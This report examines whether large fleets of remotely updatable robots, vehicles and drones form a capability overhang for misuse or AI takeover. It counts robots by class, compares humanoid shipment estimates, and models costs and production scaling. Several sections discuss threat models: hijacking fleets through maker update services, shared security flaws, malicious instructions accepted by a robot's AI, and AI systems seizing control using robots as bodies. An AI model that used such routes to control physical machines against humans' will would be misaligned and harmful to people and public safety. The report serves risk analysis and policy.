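# Fleets of remotely updatable robots as a capability overhang: takeover and misuse risk

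## What a robot capability overhang is

A robot capability overhang is the gap between what robots already in use do now and what they could do with better software. This gap interests policy analysts because many robots, vehicles and drones accept remote (over-the-air) updates, which let their makers replace the software over a network. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warned policymakers that millions of robots may be only "a software update away" from serving as the bodies of adversaries equipped with AI.

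The RAND paper starts from two trends: robots are becoming more numerous, and AI systems are becoming better at general tasks. It compares the robots to the arms and legs of a single body, for which AI could eventually supply the brain. Its main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. It notes that researchers disagree about when AGI might arrive. If AGI arrived while capable robots were at work in homes, warehouses and streets, an attacker who gained control of them could direct many at once, and each would carry out its orders with some intelligence of its own. Vermeer and colleagues compare such a robot to an insider threat because it is already in the building when the attack begins.

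The same paper predicts that the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings, and says that existing security practice could reduce the risks if companies applied it properly. Its worst cases involve robots that combine high mobility, dexterous manipulation and enough onboard computing power to run an AGI model.

Few of the machines now in use fit that description. Vermeer and colleagues call the market for humanoid robots "still nascent", and the millions of machines they refer to are cars, drones, and household and business robots. Their warning therefore combines the large number of today's simpler machines with a type of body that factories do not yet make in such quantities. The installed base is the machines of a kind already sold and still in use, as opposed to a year's production. A general-purpose robot can move about and handle objects well enough to do many different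 tasks, as a humanoid might. The warning is most serious if the installed base of general-purpose robots becomes large, which is a forecast.

### From spare computers to spare bodies

The idea of an overhang comes from earlier writing about computing hardware. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised a talk with Carl Shulman on how suddenly powerful AI might appear. If a shortage of computing power holds AI back, the first human-level AI will need roughly the largest computer its developers can afford. That would leave little capacity for a second copy, and further growth would have to wait for more hardware. If the missing piece is instead an algorithm, computers will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for it, and when they find it the world will have far more computing power than one such AI needs. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang".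 Developers could use it to run many copies at once, or faster and larger versions, so a late breakthrough would be more abrupt than an early one.

Others took up much the same argument. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why we need friendly AI*, described AIs "copied across the hardware base" until they outnumber people. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term as a situation in which large quantities of computing hardware can switch to running powerful AI as soon as the software exists. It also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, so powerful AI stays rare for a time.

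The term "overhang" has no settled meaning. The forum post *Taboo compute overhang* reports that several people gave different answers when asked what "hardware overhang" meant. A wiki entry, *Computing Overhang*, emphasizes efficiency, meaning that new algorithms use existing computing power far better than the old ones did. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one participant objected that spare hardware alone cannot explain a sudden jump, since the explanation must also cover why nobody could make good use of the hardware slightly earlier.

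That objection is weaker for robots, but it still applies. People buy a robot for a particular job, and its joints and cameras may also allow it to do others, so unused ability can build up without anyone holding back. On the other hand, if makers improve their software a little each month, the gap will close gradually. A sudden change across many machines still requires a sudden advance in software, or a long delay in applying one.

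The phrase "capability overhang" is more recent and has at least two other meanings. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in March 2023 that the language model GPT-4 had a capability overhang, because neither its developer nor the developer's partners knew everything it could do. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the remark. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the phrase for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value people and businesses get from them. With robots, the unused ability is in a physical machine.

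*Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) describes one way such ability might come into use. At present, most robot intelligence runs on the robot itself, in a model that engineers have fitted to that type of machine, so adding AI to a robot is slow and requires a deliberate choice. Isola describes an alternative in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, runs in a data centre and uses the robot as a tool. The robot sends its sensor readings to the model and receives movement commands in return. It needs no new sensors, motors or processors, and at most a software update to open the connection. Such models currently respond slowly, may be less reliable than established systems, and perform far worse than software built for a single robot. Isola expects the technique to change how quickly AI could spread through machines of every kind.

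A 2026 recall gives some idea of how fast a company can update a fleet of robots. Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis after an empty one entered a flooded road in San Antonio on 20 April, as Electrek reported in *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis over flooded road incident, deploying OTA software fix* (2026). According to the recall notice from NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, all the affected vehicles had received an interim update by that same date. The update tightened the weather limits on where the taxis could operate and revised their maps. Delivery to the whole fleet apparently took less than a day, but Waymo was still developing the full remedy when it reported the recall on 1 May.

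An update that reaches the robots also may not work as intended. Waymo updated its software on 17 November 2025 because its taxis were passing stopped school buses. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told the regulator of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made the change. An attacker who sent untested software to thousands of machines would face the same uncertainty.

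New machines arrive much more slowly than new software. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* describes a writer's visit to see Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which looked ready to spread everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a great deal, but its robots were still not everywhere, and the writer did not think that any major hardware breakthrough had been missing. An overhang matters because of this difference in speed. An AI developer or an attacker who could use the installed base of robots would avoid the years of work and the observable supply chain needed to build a robot workforce.

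### Four conditions

For RAND's warning to come true, four things must hold together:

- There are enough machines.
- Their bodies can do more than they do now.
- A common route leads to their software.
- Some person, group or AI system is able to use that route.

Researchers can test each of these separately, and the evidence for them comes from different places.

**Enough machines.** Sales and retirement figures can show how many machines are in use, but how many are enough depends on the harm in question. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, suggests in a footnote that systems far short of a robot army could pose catastrophic risks, for example if they could attack world leaders or run a biological laboratory unaided. Totals can also mislead, because they can combine machines that are not interchangeable,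 as Vermeer and colleagues do by adding together mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. A count by type and by maker is more useful.

**Bodies able to do more.** Robots differ most from computers in how much their hardware limits what new software can do. An ordinary computer can run almost any program that fits in its memory, but a robot vacuum cleaner cannot carry boxes upstairs, whatever software it has. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) gives the example of a robot with no sense of smell, which cannot detect spoiled milk before serving it. *Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by AI agents, also treats physical design as the limit on what better software can achieve. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even if a superintelligent AI found the best possible software for current hardware, robots still could not do every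 task that humans can, and it uses the dexterity of the hand to show why.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) shows how to separate the limits of a robot's body from those of its software. It revisits an August 2025 test in which two teams of Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise tried to program an off-the-shelf robot dog to retrieve a beach ball. One team had help from Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The Claude model available then could not do the tasks alone and got stuck on connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, took under 10 minutes to complete the four tasks that both teams had managed. The faster team had taken 181 minutes. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and gave approvals.

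The newer model still could not bring back the ball. People using a hand controller could, after some practice, nudge it back with the same kind of robot. The robot was therefore physically capable of a task that the model could not control it well enough to do, which is a small, directly measured capability overhang. Teleoperation, in which a person controls a machine from a distance, can serve as a similar test for other robots. The speed-up warrants more caution because the tasks were mainly programming tasks. It is better evidence of how quickly an AI system can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot than of new physical skill.

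Results from one robot body also do not transfer reliably to another. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of several robots, most of them simulated. Scores depended as much on the body and the control method as on the model. No model could make a humanoid stand up from a collapsed position. The models did much better when they could direct a pretrained controller, a separate neural network that handles balance and joint movements. For some robots, then, "better software" means both a capable general model and a controller for that particular body.

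**A common route.** A fleet is all the machines that take software or commands from the same maker or operator. The most obvious common route is the maker's update service, which is built to reach the whole fleet. A million robots from fifty unconnected makers are therefore a much harder target than a million from one. Vermeer and colleagues add two other routes: a security flaw that many robots share, and malicious instructions that a robot's AI accepts as genuine. With malicious instructions, the attacker doesn't need to replace any software. Security research and recall records can show which of these routes exist and how many machines each reaches.

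Where the AI runs also matters, and the sources differ on this. Vermeer and colleagues think that a robot without the onboard hardware to run a large AGI model is probably less useful to an adversary with AGI. In Isola's scheme, the robot doesn't need that hardware because the model runs elsewhere. If many makers connected their robots to the same few AI services, those services could become a common route into fleets that otherwise share nothing. Isola notes that the connection could be open to hacking. A robot that relies on a model in a data centre would also lose its intelligence whenever the link failed.

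**Someone or something able to use the route.** Misuse is deliberate harm by people who control or capture the machines, and Vermeer and colleagues consider everyone from lone criminals to hostile states. In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain control of society against the will of humans. Robots matter to takeover risk because current AI systems are, according to the funder Coefficient Giving, "bottlenecked by their need for human hands". Coefficient Giving lists the severity of cyberattacks on widely deployed robots as an open question, and finds that almost nobody is working out what progress in robotics implies for catastrophic risk.

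The four conditions can be tested separately, but they may not be independent. Vermeer and colleagues expect AGI to make attackers better at both breaking into digital systems and directing robots. A single advance in AI could therefore make the robots more capable and also produce an attacker who can gain access to them. In that case, multiplying the four separate probabilities would understate the risk.

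### Gaining abilities and changing hands

Vermeer and colleagues describe robots that are one "software update or hack away" from serving an adversary. The phrase covers both an increase in the robots' capabilities and a change in who controls them, and either can happen without the other.

The robot dog in Project Fetch became more capable while Anthropic's staff remained in charge of it. Hijacking a robot vacuum cleaner changes who controls it but not what it can do, and Vermeer and colleagues observe that a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. For cars and heavy drones, however, a change of control may be dangerous enough without any overhang, since a car can already cause a fatal collision.

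The distinction affects which protections are relevant. Better update security makes it harder for an outsider to take control, but doesn't stop a maker or operator who already has control and intends harm. A weaker motor limits the damage a robot can do no matter who controls it, but also makes the robot somewhat less useful.

The two changes can also happen in a single step. When an owner connects a robot to an AI model in a data centre, the robot gains abilities and the model begins to choose the robot's movements. The owner may have agreed to this and may be able to withdraw permission. Whether the robot then does what its owner wants depends on the model's behaviour and the security of the connection.

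## How many networked robots, vehicles and drones exist

Machines built for many different tasks are still rare compared with specialised ones. Manufacturers shipped about 53,000 humanoid robots between January 2025 and September 2026, which is most of the humanoids ever sold. Over the same period, factories were using about five million industrial robots, and a single car maker could send new software to two million cars.

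Nobody publishes a single count of all these machines. Vermeer and colleagues illustrate their warning with a chart comparing the number of robots worldwide with the size of the US federal workforce. The robot total comes from market and sales data, including a forecast of mobile robot shipments in 2030. It combines sales of very different machines, some of them projected, so it does not estimate how many robots are in use. It also leaves out factory arms and ordinary connected cars.

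### Cars, taxis and drones

The world has well over a billion cars. How many count as connected depends on the definition. Since 2018, the European Union has required new car models to include a mobile connection that calls the emergency services after a crash, but a car with that connection may still need a visit to a garage for new software.

Recalls give firmer numbers, because when a carmaker fixes recalled cars by remote update, the recall notice lists how many vehicles the update is meant to reach. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and changed their driver-assistance software remotely. That is nearly forty times the number of humanoid robots shipped worldwide since the start of 2025.

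There are far fewer driverless taxis. Waymo's 2026 recall over flooded roads covered 3,791 vehicles. Other companies, including Baidu and Pony.ai in China, also run fleets, so the world total is higher.

Civilian drones are harder to count because most countries rely on owners to register them. The US register contains hundreds of thousands of entries, but the lightest hobby drones are exempt, and a hobbyist's single registration can cover several drones. Annual sales would overstate the number in use, since owners crash drones, lose them or stop using them.

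### Household, service and factory robots

Robot vacuum cleaners and mops are probably the most common robots. China began to list cleaning robots separately in its customs data in 2026. In the first quarter it exported 7.75 billion yuan's worth, or 68.5% of the value of all the robot exports it lists, according to figures published by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). The data don't include unit counts, but even at an average export price of 5,000 yuan (about $740), this would be about 1.5 million machines in three months. Since people keep these robots for several years, there are likely tens of millions in homes.

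Businesses buy fewer robots but often run them in large groups. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, reported that companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, of which 117,000 were for transport and logistics. These are one year's sales, and the number in use must be several times larger. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed one million robots, mostly to move shelves, bins and parcels around its warehouses.

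Four-legged robots are the least well documented class, but the share prospectus of Unitree, a Chinese company that makes both robot dogs and humanoids, allows a rough estimate. I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* reports that Unitree's revenue from humanoids exceeded that from four-legged robots for the first time in 2025, reaching just over half the total. Robot dogs generally cost less than humanoids, so Unitree probably still sold more dogs that year. It shipped more than 4,000 humanoids, which suggests it sold at least thousands of dogs.

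Industrial robots have the best statistics, including a regularly published estimate of the worldwide stock. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) put the number in operation in 2025 at a record five million, up 9% in a year. The federation calculates the stock from past installations, assuming that a robot stays in service for about 12 years on average, rather than counting working robots directly. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots in 2025, but the estimated stock grew by only about 410,000, so the federation treated nearly 200,000 older ones as retired. Adding up past sales without allowing for retirements would overstate the stock.

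Most industrial robots are arms fixed to one spot, and new software cannot make them mobile. They are strong and precise, and they handle objects all day, but a typical arm has a tool for one job and relies on parts arriving in a known position.

### Rival counts of humanoids

At least five organisations have published counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, and the highest is more than double the lowest. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 worldwide. IDC, another market research firm, counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. ChinaTechNews (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, and that a Chinese industry alliance claimed Chinese companies alone had shipped over 30,000.

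The highest number comes from another Chinese industry body, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100. It found that China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, or 97% of the world total (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). That would put the world total at 41,000 or more.

The table below shows where the three research firms' counts differ by maker. AgiBot, based in Shanghai, and Unitree lead in all three counts. TechNode (2026) gives the makers' figures for the 19,100 total. The values in the last column are calculated by subtraction from the published numbers.

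| Research firm | World total, first half of 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | about 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,500 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,000 |

IDC has the highest total of the three, despite having the lowest figure for Unitree, because it counts about twice as many robots from smaller makers as either of the others. The 2025 counts show the same pattern. Omdia, another research firm, put AgiBot's shipments that year at 5,168 and the world total at about 13,000, as TechNode (2026) reported in January. IDC put AgiBot's shipments at almost the same number, 5,200, but the world total at around 18,000, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026).

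Differences in definition could explain much of this. Some definitions of a humanoid may require legs, while others may accept two arms on a wheeled base. Counterpoint includes some wheeled models, as it discusses Galbot, whose S1 robot has two arms and wheels, among the leading humanoid makers. Definitions may also differ on size. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) describes AgiBot's range as including full-size and half-size humanoids as well as wheeled and four-legged robots. Only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids that IDC credited to the company in 2025 were full-size. A firm that counted only full-size robots with legs would report a much smaller market.

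People counting robots may also differ on whether "shipped" covers a robot that has left the factory, reached a dealer, been rented out or stayed with the maker's own staff to collect training data. Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) adds that many of the estimates rest on the companies' own figures.

The 40,000 figure is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. If AgiBot and Unitree shipped as many robots as Counterpoint estimates, other Chinese makers would have to account for more than 23,000. But Galbot, third in Counterpoint's ranking, shipped only about 1,100. The committee may use a broader definition or count many small firms that the others miss. It also presents the number as evidence that the industry has reached full rollout, so the figure warrants some caution until the committee publishes a breakdown.

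### Estimating the humanoid stock

Counterpoint's next count, published on 3 December 2026, extended the series to the end of September. Makers shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

Counts for 2025 run from 13,000 to 18,000. Adding a reasonable middle value of 15,000 to 38,000 gives a rough stock estimate of 53,000. Using Counterpoint Research's own 2025 figure of 16,000, from *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, gives 54,000.

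Including robots sold before 2025 would raise the total of 53,000 a little. IDC's 2025 total was a 508% increase on the year before, which implies only about 3,000 humanoids in 2024. Excluding broken, scrapped and abandoned robots would lower the total, but nobody has published how many there are. Early humanoids go out of date quickly, and laboratories may keep them without using them, so the number in working order could be well below 53,000. If the Chinese committee's count is right, and the same gap applies to every period, the total would be nearer 100,000.

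One manufacturer's figure fits the lower estimate. AgiBot said it had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The research firms' figures for AgiBot since the start of 2025 add up to about 19,500. The agreement is reassuring, but the research firms may have got their numbers from AgiBot.

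Even if there were 100,000 humanoids, industrial robots would outnumber them fifty to one. The table below compares the classes. Its entries on connections and updates describe typical products, and individual models differ.

| Class | Number | Network connection and remote updates | Can it handle objects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected cars | No agreed world total; about 2 million in one Tesla recall | Connected by definition; many newer models take updates | No |
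| Driverless taxis | 3,791 in one Waymo recall | Yes, to both | No |
| Civilian drones | Hundreds of thousands on the US register | Radio link to a controller or phone; updates often go through the owner's app | Some carry loads; very few can grasp |
| Household robots | Probably tens of millions | Many use home Wi-Fi and take updates | Very few have an arm |
| Warehouse, delivery and other service robots | Almost 250,000 shipped in 2025 | Central software often directs them; updates vary by maker | Most carry loads but do not pick up single items |
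| Four-legged robots | No published total; probably thousands a year from Unitree alone | Usually connected; many take updates | Only with an added arm |
| Industrial robots | 5 million in use | Often on a factory network, not always on the internet; plant staff usually control updates | Yes, within reach of a fixed base |
| Humanoids | About 53,000 shipped since the start of 2025 | Usually connected; many take updates | Yes in principle, though some models come without working fingers |

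No class of machine yet combines large numbers, easy remote updates and the ability to handle objects in many different places. Cars and household robots lack hands, and industrial robots cannot move around. Humanoids come closest to the kind of robot that Vermeer and colleagues worry about, but fewer exist than the "millions" in the RAND warning.

### Who makes the humanoids

An update service usually reaches only one maker's machines, so the size of each maker's fleet matters as much as the total. The humanoid market is very concentrated. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), citing Counterpoint's data, reported that AgiBot had 28.8% of shipments in the third quarter of 2026, Unitree 26.1% and UBTECH 19.8%. Booster Robotics and Galbot brought the top five's share to about 85%, and all five companies are Chinese.

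These shares can change fast. UBTECH had only 4.4% in the first half of the year. Over the longer period, though, AgiBot's 20,000 robots and the roughly 15,000 that Unitree has shipped since the start of 2025 make up about two thirds of the estimated stock. If all of those robots accepted remote updates, the two companies could reach most of the world's humanoids. AgiBot's fleet, the largest, would still be about one hundredth the number of cars in Tesla's 2023 recall.

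Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, by IDC's count, and customers in China bought about 78%. Customers elsewhere bought the remaining 5,500 or so. American makers were far behind in 2025, when Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer, according to Omdia figures in Fortune (2026).

Industrial robots are also concentrated in China, but less so. China installed 354,000 in 2025, or 59% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese suppliers provided 55% of those. In *European Union's Industrial Robot Stock Hits Record 700,000 Units* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics put the number in use across the EU at more than 700,000.

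### Where humanoids are used

Most humanoids do not yet do ordinary work. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, performance, research and producing training data. Reception and guide work accounted for about 19%, manufacturing 13%, and warehousing and logistics 5%. Based on those shares, about 4,000 of the robots shipped in that period went to factories and warehouses.

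IDC's figures show a similar pattern. Laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres received about 69% of shipments, down from 83.8% a year earlier. The "data centres" are probably places where staff record robot movements to train AI, since IDC (2026) had earlier listed data collection, performances, education and guided tours among the main uses.

The split behind the 19,100 count is very different, with industrial and commercial uses making up more than 70% of shipments. The difference may be mostly in how uses are labelled, since a robot hired to dance in a shopping centre can be classed as either commercial or entertainment.

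Recent growth has been in places open to the public. More than 300 AgiBot robots have worked at a Chimelong theme park in southern China since 24 September 2026, giving performances and leading educational tours. The British supermarket chain ASDA uses 100 AgiBot robots as shopping guides. Galbot's robots have moved from trials to regular service in pharmacies, in a project with the delivery company Meituan. In industry, most projects are still trials. One exception is a tablet factory in Nanchang, where AgiBot's wheeled G2 robots test finished devices at production speed.

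Some humanoids are also starting to work around critical infrastructure. At a Beijing trade fair in August, X-Humanoid showed a robot checking high-voltage electrical cabinets, and a company representative told Tao and Zhang that such robots were already in use in several provinces. A few robots in a power facility could be more useful to an attacker than several hundred in a theme park.

In its report on 2025, Counterpoint forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car making would account for 72% of the humanoids installed in 2027. By August 2026, it was instead describing the move towards service and industrial work as happening over the next five years.

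## What humanoid robots cost and how fast production could grow

In 2026, humanoid robots sold for between about $1,500 and several hundred thousand dollars. The cheapest are small Chinese models for teaching and entertainment, but robots advertised for factory work have also become much cheaper. The table uses prices from People.cn's *Humanoide Roboter erobern den Massenmarkt* (2026), converted at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

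| Robot | Maker | Price in yuan | Price in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumi | Noetix | 9,998 | about $1,500 |
| R1 | Unitree | from 26,900 | about $4,000 |
| K1 | Booster Robotics | from 29,900 | about $4,400 |
| T1 (industrial) | Astribot | from 89,900 | about $13,000 |
| Kuavo series | Leju | 308,100 (2025 average) | about $45,000 |

Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) gave slightly different figures for the R1, reporting that its starting price fell from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan. The two reports may refer to different versions. At the top of the range, Edwards's *Humanoids won’t scale on factory floors until costs drop* (2026) reported that one leading developer put the cost of its humanoid at several hundred thousand dollars.

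The average selling price of Unitree's humanoids fell from about 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 260,000 in 2024 and 167,000 in the first nine months of 2025. These averages overstate how much cheaper a given robot became, because Unitree sold only five humanoids in 2023, all full-size, and most of those it sold later were a smaller model. The chief executive of EngineAI, a Shenzhen maker, described a steeper fall for robots built to do practical work, from over 1 million yuan to under 100,000 in three years, according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026). It is unclear whether these figures are selling prices or production costs.

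Guo Tao, a Chinese industry analyst, told People.cn that makers now spread their development and factory costs over more robots, and that Chinese suppliers have become better at making gears and motors. Design choices also affect cost. TechNode's *Noetix’s RMB9,998 Humanoid Is Just the Start* (2026) reports that Noetix set Bumi's price before production began and replaced some of the metal in its body with composites.

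### Parts and assembly

Most of the cost of a humanoid robot comes from its actuators, or powered joints. Each is usually a motor with a gearbox, position sensors and control electronics, and a humanoid needs dozens of them. *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, divides the cost of parts as follows, with the remaining 10 to 15% going on items such as wiring and cooling.

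| Part | Share of total parts cost |
|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% |
| Cameras and other sensors | 10–20% |
| Computer and control electronics | 10–15% |
| Frame and other structure | 5–10% |
| Battery | 5–10% |

McKinsey includes the hands under actuators and sensors, but the consulting firm Roland Berger lists them separately. Its *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) projects that the parts of an advanced humanoid will cost $11,000 in 2035, including $4,000 for the body's actuators and $1,400 for the hands. It projects $3,900 for the parts of a smaller, entry-level robot.

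McKinsey puts the typical cost of a humanoid's parts today at $30,000 to $150,000, but Unitree appears to build its robots for much less. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* reports that Unitree's humanoids sell for an average of 167,600 yuan and that its company-wide profit margin is nearly 60%, before research and office costs. If that margin applies to the humanoids, each one costs around 67,000 yuan, or $10,000, to make. *The Future of Humanoid Robotics*, by the security company Recorded Future, cites analysts who expect average parts costs to fall to $13,000–17,000 by the early 2030s. By that estimate of its costs, Unitree is already below this range, though most of its robots are smaller than an adult.

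Materials made up about 80% of Unitree's production costs in the first nine months of 2025, and factory labour 8%. Cheaper labour or more automated assembly would therefore lower production costs only slightly unless parts also became cheaper.

The selling price has to cover more than production. Roland Berger expects an advanced robot to sell for $20,000–30,000 in 2035, two to three times the cost of its parts. In the firm's market model, assembly, overheads and logistics account for about 15% of makers' revenue. Much of what is left after parts and these costs presumably goes to software, training and profit.

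### How costs fall as output grows

A learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time output doubles. If a robot costs C today and the learning rate is r, then after n doublings it costs C × (1 − r)^n.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, starts with a $100,000 humanoid and worldwide output of about 10,000 a year. Todd assumes a learning rate of 20%, meaning that the cost per robot falls 20% each time output doubles. Solar energy has followed roughly that rate, and estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. Raising output a thousandfold, to 10 million a year, takes about ten doublings, which would cut the cost to 100,000 × 0.8^10, or about $10,700. Todd rounds this to $10,000 and compares it with the cost of making a car.

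The answer depends heavily on the rate:

| Learning rate | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 5% | about $59,900 |
| 10% | about $34,900 |
| 20% | about $10,700 |
| 30% | about $2,800 |
| 40% | about $600 |

At a rate of 10%, the robot would still cost well over the $20,000 that McKinsey describes as the usual long-term target, while at 30% it would cost about as much as a good electric bicycle. The effect of a small difference in the assumed rate grows with every doubling, so a forecast of this kind can't be more reliable than the evidence for the rate.

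There is little such evidence for robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, lists how many doublings of output it took to halve costs in various industries. The figure for the whole economy is three, equivalent to a learning rate of about 21%, which is close to Todd's assumption. Hardware industries range from 1 to 2.5 doublings, equivalent to learning rates of roughly 50% to 24%. The only figure for robots, one doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which published no raw data to support it.

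Unitree's sales allow a rough check on the rates in the table. The company had sold about 400 humanoids by the end of 2024 and about 4,000 by September 2025, a little over three doublings. Its average price fell by 36% between 2024 and the first nine months of 2025, or about 13% per doubling. Some of that drop came from a shift to smaller robots, so the rate for a fixed design was probably lower. This evidence is weak because it covers one company over less than two years, but it doesn't support the highest rates.

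Nevertheless, several humanoids already sell for less than the $10,000 Todd projected, although world output is only about five times his starting figure. Makers reached these prices partly by building smaller and simpler robots, whereas a learning rate describes the falling cost of the same product.

### Running costs and repairs

Todd also estimated a robot's hourly cost. The hardware for a $10,000 robot that works day and night for three years costs about $0.40 an hour. Todd set annual maintenance at a third of the purchase price, which roughly doubles the hourly cost, and electricity adds about $0.03. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but Todd expected this to fall threefold each year and become negligible within six years. The total would eventually be under $1 an hour. It could fall below $0.20 if the robot's price dropped to $2,000, which Todd thought possible because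 a humanoid contains only about a tenth as much material as a car.

In the discussion *how quickly could robots scale up* on the forum LessWrong, readers thought the maintenance figure was much too low. One pointed out that the average American drives 45,000 miles in three years, while a car driven nearly nonstop would cover about a million and wear out several engines and gearboxes. The reader therefore suggested that maintenance could cost 220% of the purchase price, apparently per year. For a $10,000 robot that is about $2.50 an hour, which would make repairs the largest cost by far. Todd replied that in a mass market, robot repair shops would be as common as garages, so owners would not need to fly in specialists.

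The limited evidence on wear supports the critics. Roland Berger found that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in volume use. *Renaissance of hardware*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, says that humanoids' actuators, gears, batteries and sensors only partly meet industrial requirements for robustness and service life. Even at $3 an hour, though, a robot that could replace a worker would be cheap in rich countries. Repair costs matter more for robots that work slowly or can do only part of a job.

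### Could factories make a billion robots a year?

Todd thought that if robots could do most physical jobs, demand could reach a billion a year, and that converted car factories might meet it within five years. Todd used weight as a rough measure of industrial capacity. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. If half of that capacity could switch to robots weighing 80 kg, factories could make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounded up to a billion. The precedent is the Second World War, when car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years.

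Without car factories, production would grow much more slowly. If output doubled every year, as Tesla's car production did in many years, it would take 17 years to go from 10,000 to a billion robots a year. At 30% annual growth, which Todd treats as a lower bound, it would take about 44 years.

Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. A reader who replied to Todd's post argued that factories are rarely the bottleneck, because they depend on parts from several layers of suppliers. The reader compared humanoids to medical robots and chipmaking equipment, which technicians build in small numbers to fine tolerances, and expected that moving from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. On LessWrong, others pointed out that a robot has more motors and joints than a whole car, that people would still want cars, and that batteries for a billion robots a year might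 need ten times the world's current lithium production. Todd accepted that robots might take twice as much work to make per kilogram, but replied that converting only half the car factories would still produce half a billion robots a year.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) counted the parts that humanoid robots need and found that precision reducers are the scarcest. These gearboxes turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Their basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million a year, enough for only about 500,000 robots even if every one went into a humanoid. A billion robots would need 2,000 times the current annual supply. Car assembly plants do not make these gearboxes.

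Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful by comparison. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory would take 6 to 9 months in China if money were no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant can take 6 to 10 months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the industry would need floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories and between 40,000 and 120,000 workers.

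Their main scenario has demand for robots jumping at the end of 2027. They consider output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would need unusually good luck. If output reached 10 million and then grew 2.8-fold a year, as American fighter plane production did in wartime, it would be about 78 million two years later, less than a tenth of Todd's figure.

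The comparison is not entirely fair to Todd, because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion. Todd guessed that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than any in the past. One LessWrong reader thought that such an AI could raise production to a billion robots a year within about a year. The strongest evidence against a billion robots in five years therefore applies to a world where AI doesn't help much with building factories or designing gearboxes.

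### How fast robots could multiply

A Forethought note describes an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Forethought makes two rough estimates of how long doubling would take with today's physical technology if AI could control machines as well as people control their own bodies.

Forethought estimates how fast factories could multiply by comparing what they produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion worth of buildings and machinery. (The note prints both figures as billions.) If all of that output were new factories and machinery, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought then assumes that AI managers could make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which cuts the doubling time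 to a year or less. It expects that running factories day and night would roughly offset the extra cost of building them quickly and the cost of labour that the calculation leaves out.

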